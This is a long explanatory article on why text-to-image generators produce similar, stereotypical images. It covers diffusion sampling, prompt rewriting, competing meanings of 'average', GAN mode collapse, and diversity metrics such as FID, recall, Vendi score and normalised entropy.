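# Mode collapse and central tendency in text-to-image generation: why generated images drift toward a stereotypical mean

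## How a text-to-image model makes a picture from a prompt

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called the prompt. Such models reached the general public in 2022, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models alone. Individual pictures are often very good, but someone who sends the same short prompt ten times tends to get ten pictures with similar compositions and a similar style. Researchers use two terms for this. Mode collapse is the loss, or near disappearance, of some kinds of image, so that outputs vary less than some reference set. Central tendency is the pull of outputs toward one conventional version of a subject.

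Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, measured how similar the images from three recent models are. They took 50 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with written descriptions. One caption reads "A cat is curled up next to a light teddy bear." They requested ten images per caption from GPT Image 2 (OpenAI), MAI-Image-2.5 (Microsoft) and FLUX.2-flex (Black Forest Labs). For each set of ten, they computed a Vendi score, which is roughly a count of distinct images, from 1 if all ten are identical to 10 if no two resemble each other. They tried two image-recognition networks for measuring resemblance. The average scores ranged from 2.2 for GPT Image 2 to 3.8 for MAI-Image-2.5, so ten requests produced about as much variety as two to four distinct images. The exact score depends on how resemblance is scaled, so it is more useful for comparisons than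 as a literal count.

### Training on images and captions

A text-to-image model is trained on a very large collection of captioned images. During training, a program selects an image and its caption, damages the image, and has a neural network reconstruct it using the caption as a hint. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) describe a version in which the network receives the condition as an additional input. Their condition was a class label, such as a breed of dog; in a text-to-image model, it is a sentence or a paragraph. The network learns what cats look like from the images that contain them, rather than from written rules, so it also picks up the sofas and window light in those images.

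Early models learned mostly from text that accompanied images on the web. Developers now often have another model write the captions. *Lens* (2026), a report on training a text-to-image model, includes the instruction given to the captioning model. It must write one paragraph of under 500 words that describes the main objects (with their colour, texture and posture), their relations and the background accurately enough to reconstruct the image from the words. Training data captioned this way rarely includes a caption as short as "a cat".

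### From static to picture, step by step

Much of the published work concerns diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from random static in many steps. Training runs the other way. It takes a clean image x and mixes in random noise ε:

z = αx + σε

The weights α and σ set how much of the image and how much noise the mixture contains. At α = 1 and σ = 0 it is the clean image, and at α = 0 and σ = 1 it is pure noise. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) uses this formula for both conventional diffusion models and the closely related flow models, which blend image and noise along a straight line.

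The network receives the noisy image z, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the true image x. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between the estimate and x, summed over the pixels. Many implementations estimate the noise instead. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the two are equivalent, because either estimate can be computed from the other given z.

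Squared error favours averages. Suppose a pixel could be 0 or 10 with even odds, and the noise hides which. A guess of 0 costs nothing half the time and 100 the other half, so 50 on average; a guess of 5 costs 25 every time. No other guess does better than 5. A perfectly trained network therefore outputs

x̂ = E[x | z, c]

which is the mean of all clean images compatible with the noisy image z and the caption c, weighted by their probability. *Posterior Matching Distillation* adds a caution: this mean is a single estimate, and it does not describe the range of clean images that could lie behind the same static.

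To make a new picture, the program begins with static alone. A random number generator fills a grid with noise, and the number that sets the generator going is the seed. Then a loop starts. The network estimates the clean image from the current noisy one. The sampler, the routine that runs the loop, moves part of the way toward that estimate, which leaves a slightly less noisy image, and the network makes a fresh estimate from there. In the deterministic variant that Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, set out, the next image is

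z′ = α′x̂ + σ′ε̂

that is, the estimated image and the estimated noise, remixed in the proportions of the next and lower noise level. Other samplers add a little new noise at every step. The original procedure typically needed about 1,000 steps; later ones get by with far fewer.

With the prompt fixed, the variety has to come from the seed and from any noise added during generation. Even the same prompt and seed do not always give the same picture. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested six models on three types of graphics processor and found that the image can change when the processor handles a request in a batch with others instead of alone. The new image was usually as valid as the old one, though images for prompts with digits were sometimes visibly worse. This makes experiments harder to repeat exactly. It matters less for studies of variety, which compare many seeds anyway, provided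 they keep hardware and batch sizes the same across the models they compare.

### Why the finished picture is not a blur

A network that predicts averages sounds like a machine for making averaged pictures. The loop prevents that.

At the start, the static holds no information about the picture, so every image that fits the caption is still possible, and the network's estimate is the mean of them all. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives this as the reason predictions are blurry at high noise levels. The sampler takes only a small step toward that mean. Fewer clean images are compatible with the result, so the next estimate is the mean of a smaller group, and the group keeps shrinking with each step. By the end it contains only near-identical images, so their mean is sharp.

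A one-pixel picture shows the whole process in numbers. Suppose the pixel is black (−1) in half the training images and white (+1) in the other half. The ideal prediction is then exactly tanh(αz/σ²), where α² + σ² = 1. If the seed gives a noise value of 0.5, the prediction at pure static is 0, a mid-grey that occurs in no training image. Along the deterministic path, in the limit of very small steps, the prediction rises to 0.05 at α = 0.1, 0.33 at α = 0.5 and 0.999 at α = 0.9, and the pixel ends white. Every positive starting value ends white and every negative one black, so half of the seeds give each colour and practically none gives grey. If 90% of the training images were white, 90% of the seeds would end white.

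So the averaging inside the steps does not by itself reduce variety. Pfrommer and colleagues state the general result that the exact process, run with a condition, turns random noise into samples from the data distribution for that condition. If a product returns ten similar images, the cause must be the training data, the errors of a real network, or what developers do afterwards. Two candidates of the last kind are classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that trades variety for fidelity, and preference tuning, further training that rewards images people rate highly.

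Early steps in the loop set the overall structure, and later ones add fine detail. According to *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), paths from different seeds show a strong lock-in during the early steps, while the layout is forming. Two pictures of a cat can therefore have the same composition even if their fine details differ.

### What a prompt leaves open

The conditional distribution is the range of images a model can produce for one prompt, along with how likely each kind is. Ten pictures made from ten seeds are ten draws from this distribution. The more the prompt specifies, the less variety one would expect among them.

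An underspecified prompt leaves visible features open, such as the shape of the roof in "a house". *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) pairs each prompt with a factor of variation, a feature in which the images could differ. For "An image of an apple", the factor is colour. This gives human judges a specific question, since two sets of apples may be easier to rank for variety of colour than for variety in general.

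The prompt leaves open not only the apple's colour but also whether it is whole or cut, on a branch or in a bowl, and near the camera or far away. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) notes that images contain more information than simple text, so all prompts are underspecified to some degree. A square image 1,024 pixels wide has over three million colour values, and the model has to fill in every one, whether or not the user thought about it. The model's default is the feature it supplies when the prompt does not ask for one. Triaridis and colleagues locate the sameness of generated images in these defaults. Changing the prompt changes the picture, which creates an impression of variety, but the models keep settling the open features in the same way.

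### The parts around the generator

Commercial image generators in late 2026 are rarely bare diffusion models, and some are not diffusion models at all. Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* reports that OpenAI confirmed its 4o image model is autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. The account of noise and means does not apply to such a system, but the idea of a conditional distribution still does, because every generator has one.

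The prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's prompt before the image is generated, matters more for the question of sameness. OpenAI's developer documentation, which covers the GPT-Image-2.5 models, describes this step as automatic and gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the request had left unclear, and adds a description that the user hadn't asked for: "Both animals are cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style."

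Developers use a rewriter because it brings the user's eight words closer to the paragraphs the network learned from. *i1* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, compared mixtures of long and short captions. The best scores on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, came from training only on long captions and lengthening short prompts at the time of use. A typical instruction to a rewriter, which *PRISM* (2026) reproduces, is to keep the user's intent and add suitable details of attributes, scene, composition and style. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) says that rewriting removes ambiguity the generator would otherwise resolve arbitrarily, and argues that each generator needs its own rewriter.

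Arbitrary resolution, however, is one place where variety could come from. With a rewriter in front, the choice of details happens in two stages:

p(image | prompt) = Σ p(rewrite | prompt) · p(image | rewrite)

where the sum runs over all the rewrites the language model might produce. If it tends to write the same details, the images will converge however varied the generator is. If it writes different ones each time, it can spread out the images of a narrow generator. Triaridis and colleagues tested several arrangements on their 50 captions, with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter. The figures are Vendi scores for sets of ten images, from one of the two recognition networks.

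| Generator | Caption alone | Ten separate rewrites | Ten rewrites made together | Details sampled from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 2.16 | 3.19 | 4.32 | 6.73 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 3.77 | 3.44 | 4.55 | 6.68 |
| FLUX.2-flex | 3.25 | 3.44 | 4.44 | 6.77 |

Separate rewriting most closely matches what happens when ten strangers send the same request. It made GPT Image 2's pictures more varied, did little for FLUX.2-flex and made MAI-Image-2.5's pictures slightly less varied. Producing all the rewrites in a single call that aimed at diversity increased variety for all three models, but requests from different people do not share a call. For the last column, the researchers catalogued 28,875 properties of MS-COCO photographs, sampled combinations according to how they occur in the photographs, and had the language model turn each combination into a coherent instruction.

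Some products also plan the picture. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the documentation for its Gemini image models, describes a "thinking" process that reasons about complex prompts and makes interim images to refine the composition before producing the final image. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 first researches the prompt, plans the composition and can search the web. An outsider who tests such a product tests all these parts together, and cannot easily tell whether a recurring detail came from the generator, the rewriter or the plan.

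### Three separate questions

Complaints about sameness often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same model.

Which version of a subject a model draws by default is a separate matter from how much its pictures vary. If a model usually responds to "an apple" with a red apple on a wooden table, different training images might have made the default a green apple in a bowl without making the pictures any more varied.

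Two models can have the same default but differ in how widely their pictures vary around it. If one model returns red apples 70 times in 100 and another returns them all 100 times, both default to red, but only the second has lost the green ones. A single picture from each model would not reveal this difference.

Another test is whether the model departs from its default when the prompt specifies a feature, such as a sliced green apple in snow. In the last column of the table, the same three generators that produced two to four distinct images from a bare caption produced more than six when the instructions varied. They could therefore generate much of the missing variety but did so too rarely. Triaridis and colleagues base their method on this distinction between what a model can generate and how often it does. However, their details came from ordinary photographs of everyday scenes, and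 a model that can vary those details may still fail when asked for something its training images rarely contained.

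## What "average" can mean for a set of images

A set of images has more than one kind of average, and these averages can look nothing alike. People often complain that image generators output the average, and the artist and writer Hito Steyerl suggests the same by calling generated pictures "mean images", but the complaint could refer to any of these averages.

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs captioned "a house", 60 show a gabled roof, with two slopes that meet at a ridge, and 40 show a flat roof. At least four different pictures could be called the average of this set.

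One kind of average is the pixel mean, the average colour at each position over all 100 photographs. Suppose the houses line up exactly, and consider a pixel just below the ridge. In 60 photographs it shows dark roof, with a brightness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the other 40 it shows sky, with a brightness of 200. The mean is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110, a grey that matches neither the roof nor the sky. The full average would show a flat-topped house with a faint gable above it. Real photographs of houses do not line up, so their pixel mean is closer to a featureless blur.

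"Average" can also mean the most common kind of image, which here is a gabled house. But which kind is most common depends on how one sorts the photographs. If 20 of the gabled houses are brick, 20 are stone and 20 are timber, while 35 of the flat-roofed houses are white concrete, then sorting by both roof and wall makes a flat-roofed white concrete house the most common kind.

A third possibility is the single most probable image, meaning the exact arrangement of pixels with the highest probability density under a model. Density is probability per unit of volume in the space of all possible images. We can't tell from the counts of 60 and 40 which image this is.

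Finally, people have a sense of which houses are typical, meaning good examples of a house. They might choose one with a chimney even if only 10 of the 100 photographs show a chimney. (A stereotype is a narrower idea, which involves a social group or a place.)

A generator is supposed to reproduce the variety in the set, not return any of these averages. If asked for "a house" many times, a faithful sampler returns gabled and flat roofs in the proportion 60 to 40, while a collapsed one might return them 95 to 5. The chance that ten requests in a row all give gabled roofs is about 0.6% with the faithful sampler and 60% with the collapsed one. Every image from either sampler could still be a sharp, believable house.

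### Galton's composite portraits

In *Composite Portraits* (1879), the scientist Francis Galton described how to make something close to a pixel mean with a camera. He collected portraits of similar size and pose and hung them one in front of another on a pair of pins, so that the eyes lined up. If one portrait took 80 seconds to copy properly, he exposed the same photographic plate to each of eight portraits for ten seconds. He wrote that the result "represents no man in particular", though nobody glancing at it would doubt that it showed a living person.

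The outlines in Galton's composite portraits came out as soft bands, and he pointed out that the width of a band measures how far the individual faces depart from the common type. He also tested whether the order of exposure mattered by combining three portraits in all six possible orders, and found that at least four of the six composites were closely alike.

Galton's composites look like faces because the original faces had so much in common and because he had lined them up. In *Generic images*, a lecture on the same work, he explained that middling features outnumber extreme ones and reinforce each other, so the result is not the "mere smudge" one might expect. In photographs of a hundred houses taken from different distances and angles, the features would overlap much less, and the average would be blurrier.

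Galton later objected to calling his pictures means. In a letter of 1888, printed as *Composite portraiture*, he argued that a true mean would have sharp outlines, whereas a composite is an aggregate full of ghosts. He was thinking of a mean of shapes, made by measuring the faces, averaging the measurements, and adjusting every portrait to those proportions before combining them. If the gabled roofs in the house photographs slope at 40 degrees and the flat ones at 0, the average slope is 24 degrees, and a draughtsman could draw that house with clean lines. The house would look real but match none of the 100 photographs. So a sharp picture can still be an average. But an exact diffusion sampler would not draw the 24-degree roof, because it reproduces the 60/40 split between gabled and flat roofs.

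According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Galton invented composite photography while imagining a society that bred geniuses and abolished criminals, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He made his first composites from photographs of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, in which he was looking for criminal types. Averaging removed the features he was looking for, and the composites were better looking than the men in them. Galton had to conclude that they showed "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime", though nothing in the pictures supports this.

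The Spectator raised a different objection in February 1882. It argued that classifying things means deliberately choosing which qualities to generalise and leaving out the rest, whereas a composite blends whatever is on the plate. This fairly describes how a pixel mean differs from a typical example. A person who pictures a typical house ignores the parked car and the weather, but the pixel mean includes both.

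### Searching for the densest images

Diffusion models do not return pixel means, because their estimates sharpen as the noise falls. They may instead return the most probable image. Researchers had credited the quality of guided diffusion models to their avoidance of low-density images, the odd and broken ones. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) tested what images look like when a sampler is pushed as far as possible toward high density.

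They first derived an equation that starts from a half-noisy image and tracks the peak of the distribution of clean images that could have produced it. The equation is exact when the peak moves smoothly as the noise falls, which does not always happen. It is also impractical, because each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as an ordinary evaluation of the network for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, and about 400,000 times as much for images 256 pixels wide.

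So they dropped the costly terms, which vanish when the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. What remains is

dy = [f(s)·y − g²(s)·∇log p(y)] ds

where y is the current image, s is the noise level and p is the density of noisy images at that level. The term ∇log p(y) is the direction in which density rises fastest, while f and g are fixed by the noise schedule. A standard random sampler combines this same pull toward denser images with a dose of fresh noise at each step. The high-density sampler keeps the pull and leaves out the noise. (The ordinary deterministic sampler adds no noise either, but uses only half the pull.) In practice, the program runs an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, the threshold, and then switches to the high-density equation for the rest of the way.

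On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared the results at several thresholds with 512 ordinary completions of the same half-noisy images, none of which had a higher density. They then ran the sampler on larger models trained by others. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, which is the negative logarithm of the density divided by the number of colour values in the image. Lower scores mean higher density, and they can fall below zero because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The last column shows the score for whichever of two threshold settings gave the higher density.

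| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, many kinds of object, 64 pixels wide | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| FFHQ, faces, 256 pixels wide | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 pixels wide | 0.77 | −1.15 |

These gaps are larger than they look. For the faces, a difference of about 5 bits for each of 196,608 colour values makes the density of the high-density images roughly 10 to the power of 297,000 times higher.

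Switching at a high noise level produced blank images. Switching at a moderate level produced cartoons, with flat colours and simplified outlines, and switching at a low level produced blurred photographs. The training collections contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model from 2022, showed the same pattern of cartoons and blur, even though the researchers began every prompt with "A photo of".

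The sampler relies on an approximation, so the images it finds are much denser but not guaranteed to be the densest. In a separate test that did not depend on the sampler, the researchers took 192 photographs of faces, blurred each one at six strengths, and computed the density of every image. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blur raised it more. Over all 1,344 images, density and compressed file size had a correlation of 97% in strength, with denser images having smaller files. That figure probably overstates the relationship, since it includes pictures blurred almost to nothing. *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), a follow-up on a different model, found a correlation of at most 84%. It also reports that the trend holds among ordinary samples, where the smoother images are denser.

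A blurred face can be more "probable" than a sharp one because "probable" here refers to probability density. Suppose that in a collection of photographs, one in a thousand shows a plain white wall and one in a thousand shows a hedge in full leaf. The wall pictures are nearly identical, so their thousandth of the probability sits in a tiny region of the space of images. The hedge pictures differ in every leaf, so their thousandth is spread over an enormous region, and any one of them has a very low density. Karczewski and colleagues describe this in terms of the number of ways an image can vary locally, most of which are removed by blur and flat colour.

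Part of the preference for simple images may come from the networks themselves. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of model and found simple images near the top in nearly every case. DINOv2 did not fit the pattern, which they attribute to the low resolution of the test images. They also retrained one model, iGPT, on only the most complex image in the training set, and its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the fully trained model's. If a model trained on one complex image still ranks simple ones highest, then the peak of density reveals little about what is common in the training data. For the prompt "a house", the peak might be a small pale box on a white background whether 60% or 6% of the training photographs showed gabled roofs.

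### Why ordinary samples miss the peak

A sampler almost never returns the most probable image. Adding more features to the house example shows why. Suppose a picture of a house has 100 independent features, such as a gabled or flat roof, brick or timber walls, and open or closed curtains. Each feature has a common option with a probability of 60% and a rarer one with a probability of 40%.

The most probable single house has the common option for every feature. Its probability is 0.6 to the power of 100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice it never appears. Any particular house with 60 common options and 40 rare ones is about 11 million times less probable than that, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such houses, and together they account for 8% of all samples. About 97% of samples have between 50 and 70 common options. A faithful sampler returns these mixed houses because there are so many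 of them, even though each is less probable than the house with only common options. Real features are not independent, so the actual numbers would differ, but the same principle applies.

The same thing happens with continuous colour values. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use a Gaussian distribution centred on a uniformly grey image. Each of d colour values varies independently around mid-grey with standard deviation σ. The grey image is both the mean and the point of highest density. A sample, however, differs from it by about σ at every one of the d positions, and these differences add up to a distance of

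√(σ² + σ² + … + σ²) = σ√d

For a square colour image 1,024 pixels wide, d is about 3.1 million and the distance is about 1,774σ, with a spread of less than 1σ. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell far from the centre. They look like static, and none resembles the grey image. The region where samples fall is called the typical set, a technical term unrelated to what people find typical.

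Nalisnick and his co-authors conjectured that something similar holds for trained image models. They cite earlier work on a model trained on pictures of clothing, in which an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, even though nobody had ever seen the model generate one.

The thin shell is too simple a picture of real photographs. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to compute densities directly and applied it to 50,000 ImageNet test images, in greyscale and 64 pixels wide. The highest and lowest densities differed by a factor of about 10^14,000, whereas images in a thin shell like the Gaussian's would have nearly equal densities. The images with the highest density showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest were full of fine texture. Both kinds appear in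 the same collection because textured images occupy so much more volume that it almost cancels their lower density.

This result shows that ordinary samples do not all have middling density. Some ordinary photographs have very high density, and a faithful sampler should return them as often as they occur, without favouring them for their density. The cartoons and blank images have even higher density, but ordinary samplers practically never produce them.

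### What people find typical

Peak density is a poor stand-in for what a person means by a typical house if it leads to blank walls and blurred faces. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate unusual examples of a category. They first considered finding them with the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates, but these did not agree with human judgement. They instead used the features that an image classifier computes, where distances correspond better to the similarities people see. For each category, such as a breed of dog, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of the real photographs and scored every image by how well its features fitted that Gaussian.

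An image near the centre of this feature distribution is much closer to what people usually mean by a typical example. Ordinary samples from the diffusion model had nearly the same spread of scores as the real photographs. Most were conventional and a few were unusual, because the same was true of the photographs. So a diffusion model with no added steering came fairly close to the faithful sampler, at least for the categories in standard research collections. The result does not cover the long text prompts and extra processing used in current products.

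A model's density can also indicate how typical an image is of its category, if one measures how the density changes when the category is known. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks real ImageNet photographs by a score that combines the density computed with the category and the density computed without it, controlled by an exponent ω. For hammerhead sharks, the top-ranked photographs shown had simple compositions when ω was low, and included more complex scenes and features representative of the category when ω was higher. The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because a plain blue background has a high density under any caption, while the density of a hammer-shaped head rises greatly when the caption includes the word "hammerhead".

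### When a model does return the average

The claim that "the model outputs the average" is false if it refers to pixels. The pixel mean of varied houses is a smear, while generators return houses with edges. Fine detail is a small exception. *Momentum Guidance* (Liao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that flow models used without guidance often give diffuse images with blurry textures, and suggests that the networks average over many plausible details. This averaging blurs the texture of bricks, but it doesn't merge a gabled roof with a flat one. The paper's experiments used large models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, both from 2024.

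The statement is also false if "average" means the image with the highest probability density. The densest images found so far are blank, blurred or cartoon-like, and ordinary samples have vastly lower density. These experiments used research models and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Outsiders cannot repeat them on a closed product such as GPT-Image-2.5, because they require the network's predictions at every step. But if such a product returned its densest images, users would have noticed that they were empty.

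A model can return the common option, or the typical one, too often. In the earlier example of a house with 100 features, two pictures from the faithful sampler match on about 52 of them. If the model collapses so that it produces each common option 95% of the time instead of 60%, two of its pictures match on about 90. Even this model returns the completely conventional house only about once in 170 attempts, and no single picture is blurred or blended. Yet someone who looked at ten of them would reasonably say that the model keeps drawing the same average house.

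That complaint can describe two different errors. A model exaggerates a majority feature if it puts gables on 95% of its houses when 60% of the houses in the photographs have them. A model that puts chimneys on 70% of its houses, when only 10% of those in the photographs have one, has made a minority feature its default because the conventional idea of a house includes a chimney. Its pictures have moved away from the most common kind of house and toward the conventional one. Telling these errors apart requires counting features in many outputs and comparing the counts with a reference set.

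## Mode collapse and the measurement of variety

The term "mode collapse" originally named a training failure in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compared the method to counterfeiting in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, like counterfeiters printing banknotes. A second network, the discriminator, receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real, like police checking the notes. The two networks train in alternation, each against the current version of the other.

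For any given generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_data and p_gen are the probabilities of that image among the real and the generated ones. Take the 100 photographs of houses again, 60 with gabled roofs and 40 with flat ones, and suppose the generator draws only gables. Gabled houses then score 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 0.375, while a flat roof would score 0.4/(0.4 + 0) = 1. A generator that trains against this frozen discriminator does best by switching entirely to flat roofs. Once the discriminator catches up, flat roofs score 0.29 and gabled ones score 1, so the generator has reason to switch back. Only when it draws the two in the proportion 60 to 40 do both score 0.5, and then it gains nothing by changing.

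Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this faithful mixture if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every stage. Real training meets neither condition exactly. They warned that a generator that trains too long between updates of the discriminator may produce the same image from many different random inputs, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario".

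Mode collapse is named after the modes, or peaks, of the data. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the data have several modes and the generator produces only some of them. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) shows a generator cycling from one kind of output to the next on a toy dataset. The tutorial says that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common, with many images sharing the same colours or textures, or showing the same dog from different angles. Early text-to-image GANs also had this fault but, according to the tutorial, were still useful because a caption fits many images and the user needs only one.

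### Why diffusion models should cover every mode

A diffusion model has no discriminator to fool. During training, every photograph takes its turn as the target, so a network that ignored flat roofs would make large errors on 40 of the 100 houses. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, describe the training objective as a reweighted bound on likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the real data. Likelihood punishes omissions severely. If a model draws flat roofs 5% of the time instead of 40%, its average penalty compared with a faithful model is

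0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) = 0.56

If the model draws them once in a thousand times, the penalty is 2.09, and the penalty grows without limit as their share approaches zero. Researchers call such an objective "mode-covering".

Early results supported the expectation. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) compared diffusion models with BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, on small ImageNet images. Recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something a model produces, was 0.71 to 0.72 for the diffusion models and 0.59 for BigGAN-deep, even with the sampling settings that favoured BigGAN-deep's recall. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, states that likelihood-based models do not exhibit mode collapse as GANs do.

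The difference in variety between GANs and diffusion models is less clear-cut than it first seemed. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists recall on larger ImageNet images, 256 pixels wide, as 0.28 for BigGAN-deep but 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN. The latter is close to the 0.57 and 0.59 of two well-known diffusion and flow models. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs owed part of their image quality to giving up variety, so they used an early form of guidance to give diffusion models the same option. The diffusion training objective favours coverage, but since 2021 developers have deliberately traded some of that coverage for image quality during sampling.

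Today "mode collapse" usually means too little variety for a single prompt. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) calls this "diversity collapse" and proposes a remedy for FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, none of which is a GAN. These models can draw cats, cathedrals and container ships, so they have not collapsed in the old sense, yet each may keep drawing nearly the same cat. The old explanation does not carry over either, because a generator chasing its discriminator plays no part in ordinary diffusion training. *Breaking the Lock-in* calls the root cause of the newer problem largely unexamined. (Model collapse, which happens when models train on the output of earlier models, is a different phenomenon.)

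### Too little variety compared with what?

Researchers use at least three references to judge collapse: the training data, the world, and an even spread over all the options. A model can match one of these and still count as collapsed when judged against another.

Suppose that 60% of real houses have gabled roofs and the rest have flat ones, and that captions never mention gables but mention flat roofs three times out of four. Of 100 representative photographs, 30 will have captions such as "a flat-roofed house". The other 70, captioned "a house", will show 60 gabled roofs and 10 flat ones. A model that learns this distribution perfectly will generate gabled roofs 86% of the time for the prompt "a house". Its output matches the training data but is collapsed relative to real houses. A model that generates 60% gabled roofs matches real houses but not the training data for that prompt. One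 that generates 50% has the most variety but matches neither.

The right reference depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether training worked needs the training data. Someone worried that images mislead people about the world needs facts about the world, which Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used in *Stable Bias* (2023). They generated portraits of people in 146 occupations, captioned them with another model, and compared the captions with US labour statistics, in which women hold 47% of these jobs on average. Among captions that mentioned gender, women appeared in 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. An even spread across genders would be close to the 47% average, but far from the actual share in an occupation where 90% of workers are women. An even spread of options may still be best for a designer who wants ideas, because the rare options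 are the useful ones.

Some studies report that outputs resemble each other without using any reference for comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises this practice in research on language models. An earlier paper had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which are bound to differ. The critique argues for comparing them with answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Against that baseline, the earlier paper's answers were still two to three times as likely to count as highly similar, so some repetition remained. The same caution applies to images, because ten pictures of apples will resemble each other more than they resemble a picture of a bridge, however varied the apples are.

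### What the measures count

The most widely used score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and FID compares the mean and spread of these features in the generated set with those in a real set. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Let the feature be 1 for a gabled roof and 0 for a flat one. The real houses have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. A collapsed generator that draws 95% gables has 0.95 and 0.22, which gives a score of 0.20. But a generator with the correct mixture of roofs gets the same 0.20 if some flaw in its textures shifts the feature by 0.44 in every image. Albuquerque and colleagues object to FID for this reason: it mixes variety with fidelity.

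Recall separates the two. The usual method draws a neighbourhood around each generated image, reaching as far as its third or fifth nearest neighbour in the generated set, and calculates the share of real images that fall inside any of them. Recall depends much more on whether a kind of image appears at all than on how often it appears. Among 50,000 pictures from the collapsed generator, 2,500 have flat roofs, which is probably enough to cover the real flat-roofed images. So a model can have good recall and still give almost every user a gabled roof.

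The Vendi score, which Triaridis and colleagues used on GPT Image 2, needs no real images. It starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of images in a set. The program divides this table by the number of images n and computes its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and behave like the shares of distinct kinds in the set. The score is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two images, the Vendi score is 2 if they have nothing in common, about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical. The score depends heavily on the network used to measure similarity. Albuquerque and colleagues found that it matched human rankings for about 65% of the pairs of image sets that people could rank, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% for the pairs with the largest differences.

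Normalised entropy works on a feature that one can name and count. If the k listed options for a feature have shares p, it equals

−Σ p log₂ p / log₂ k

The faithful generator, with 60% gabled and 40% flat roofs, scores 0.97, while the collapsed one, with 95% and 5%, scores 0.29. The table gives all four measures for both generators. Its Vendi scores are calculated as if a network had rated houses with the same type of roof as identical and houses with different types as having nothing in common.

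| Measure | 60% gabled, 40% flat | 95% gabled, 5% flat |
|---|---|---|
| FID, one feature (lower is better) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Recall, large sample | about 1 | about 1 |
| Vendi score | 1.96 | 1.22 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Entropy does not show which option a generator favors. A generator that draws 95% flat roofs also scores 0.29, although its default is the opposite. The score also depends on the list of options. Adding "domed" to the list when no picture shows a dome lowers the faithful generator's score from 0.97 to 0.61, even though the pictures are the same.

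### Twelve models and 720,000 images

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) used normalised entropy to measure variety in 720,000 generated images. They chose 100 common concepts, such as a cookie, a suitcase or a princess. For each concept, a language model wrote three prompts with ordinary settings and three with odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". It also listed features that the prompts left open and the possible values of each. Twelve models each generated 100 images per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions about every image, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" Its answers matched the majority of three human judges in 90% of 1,000 test cases.

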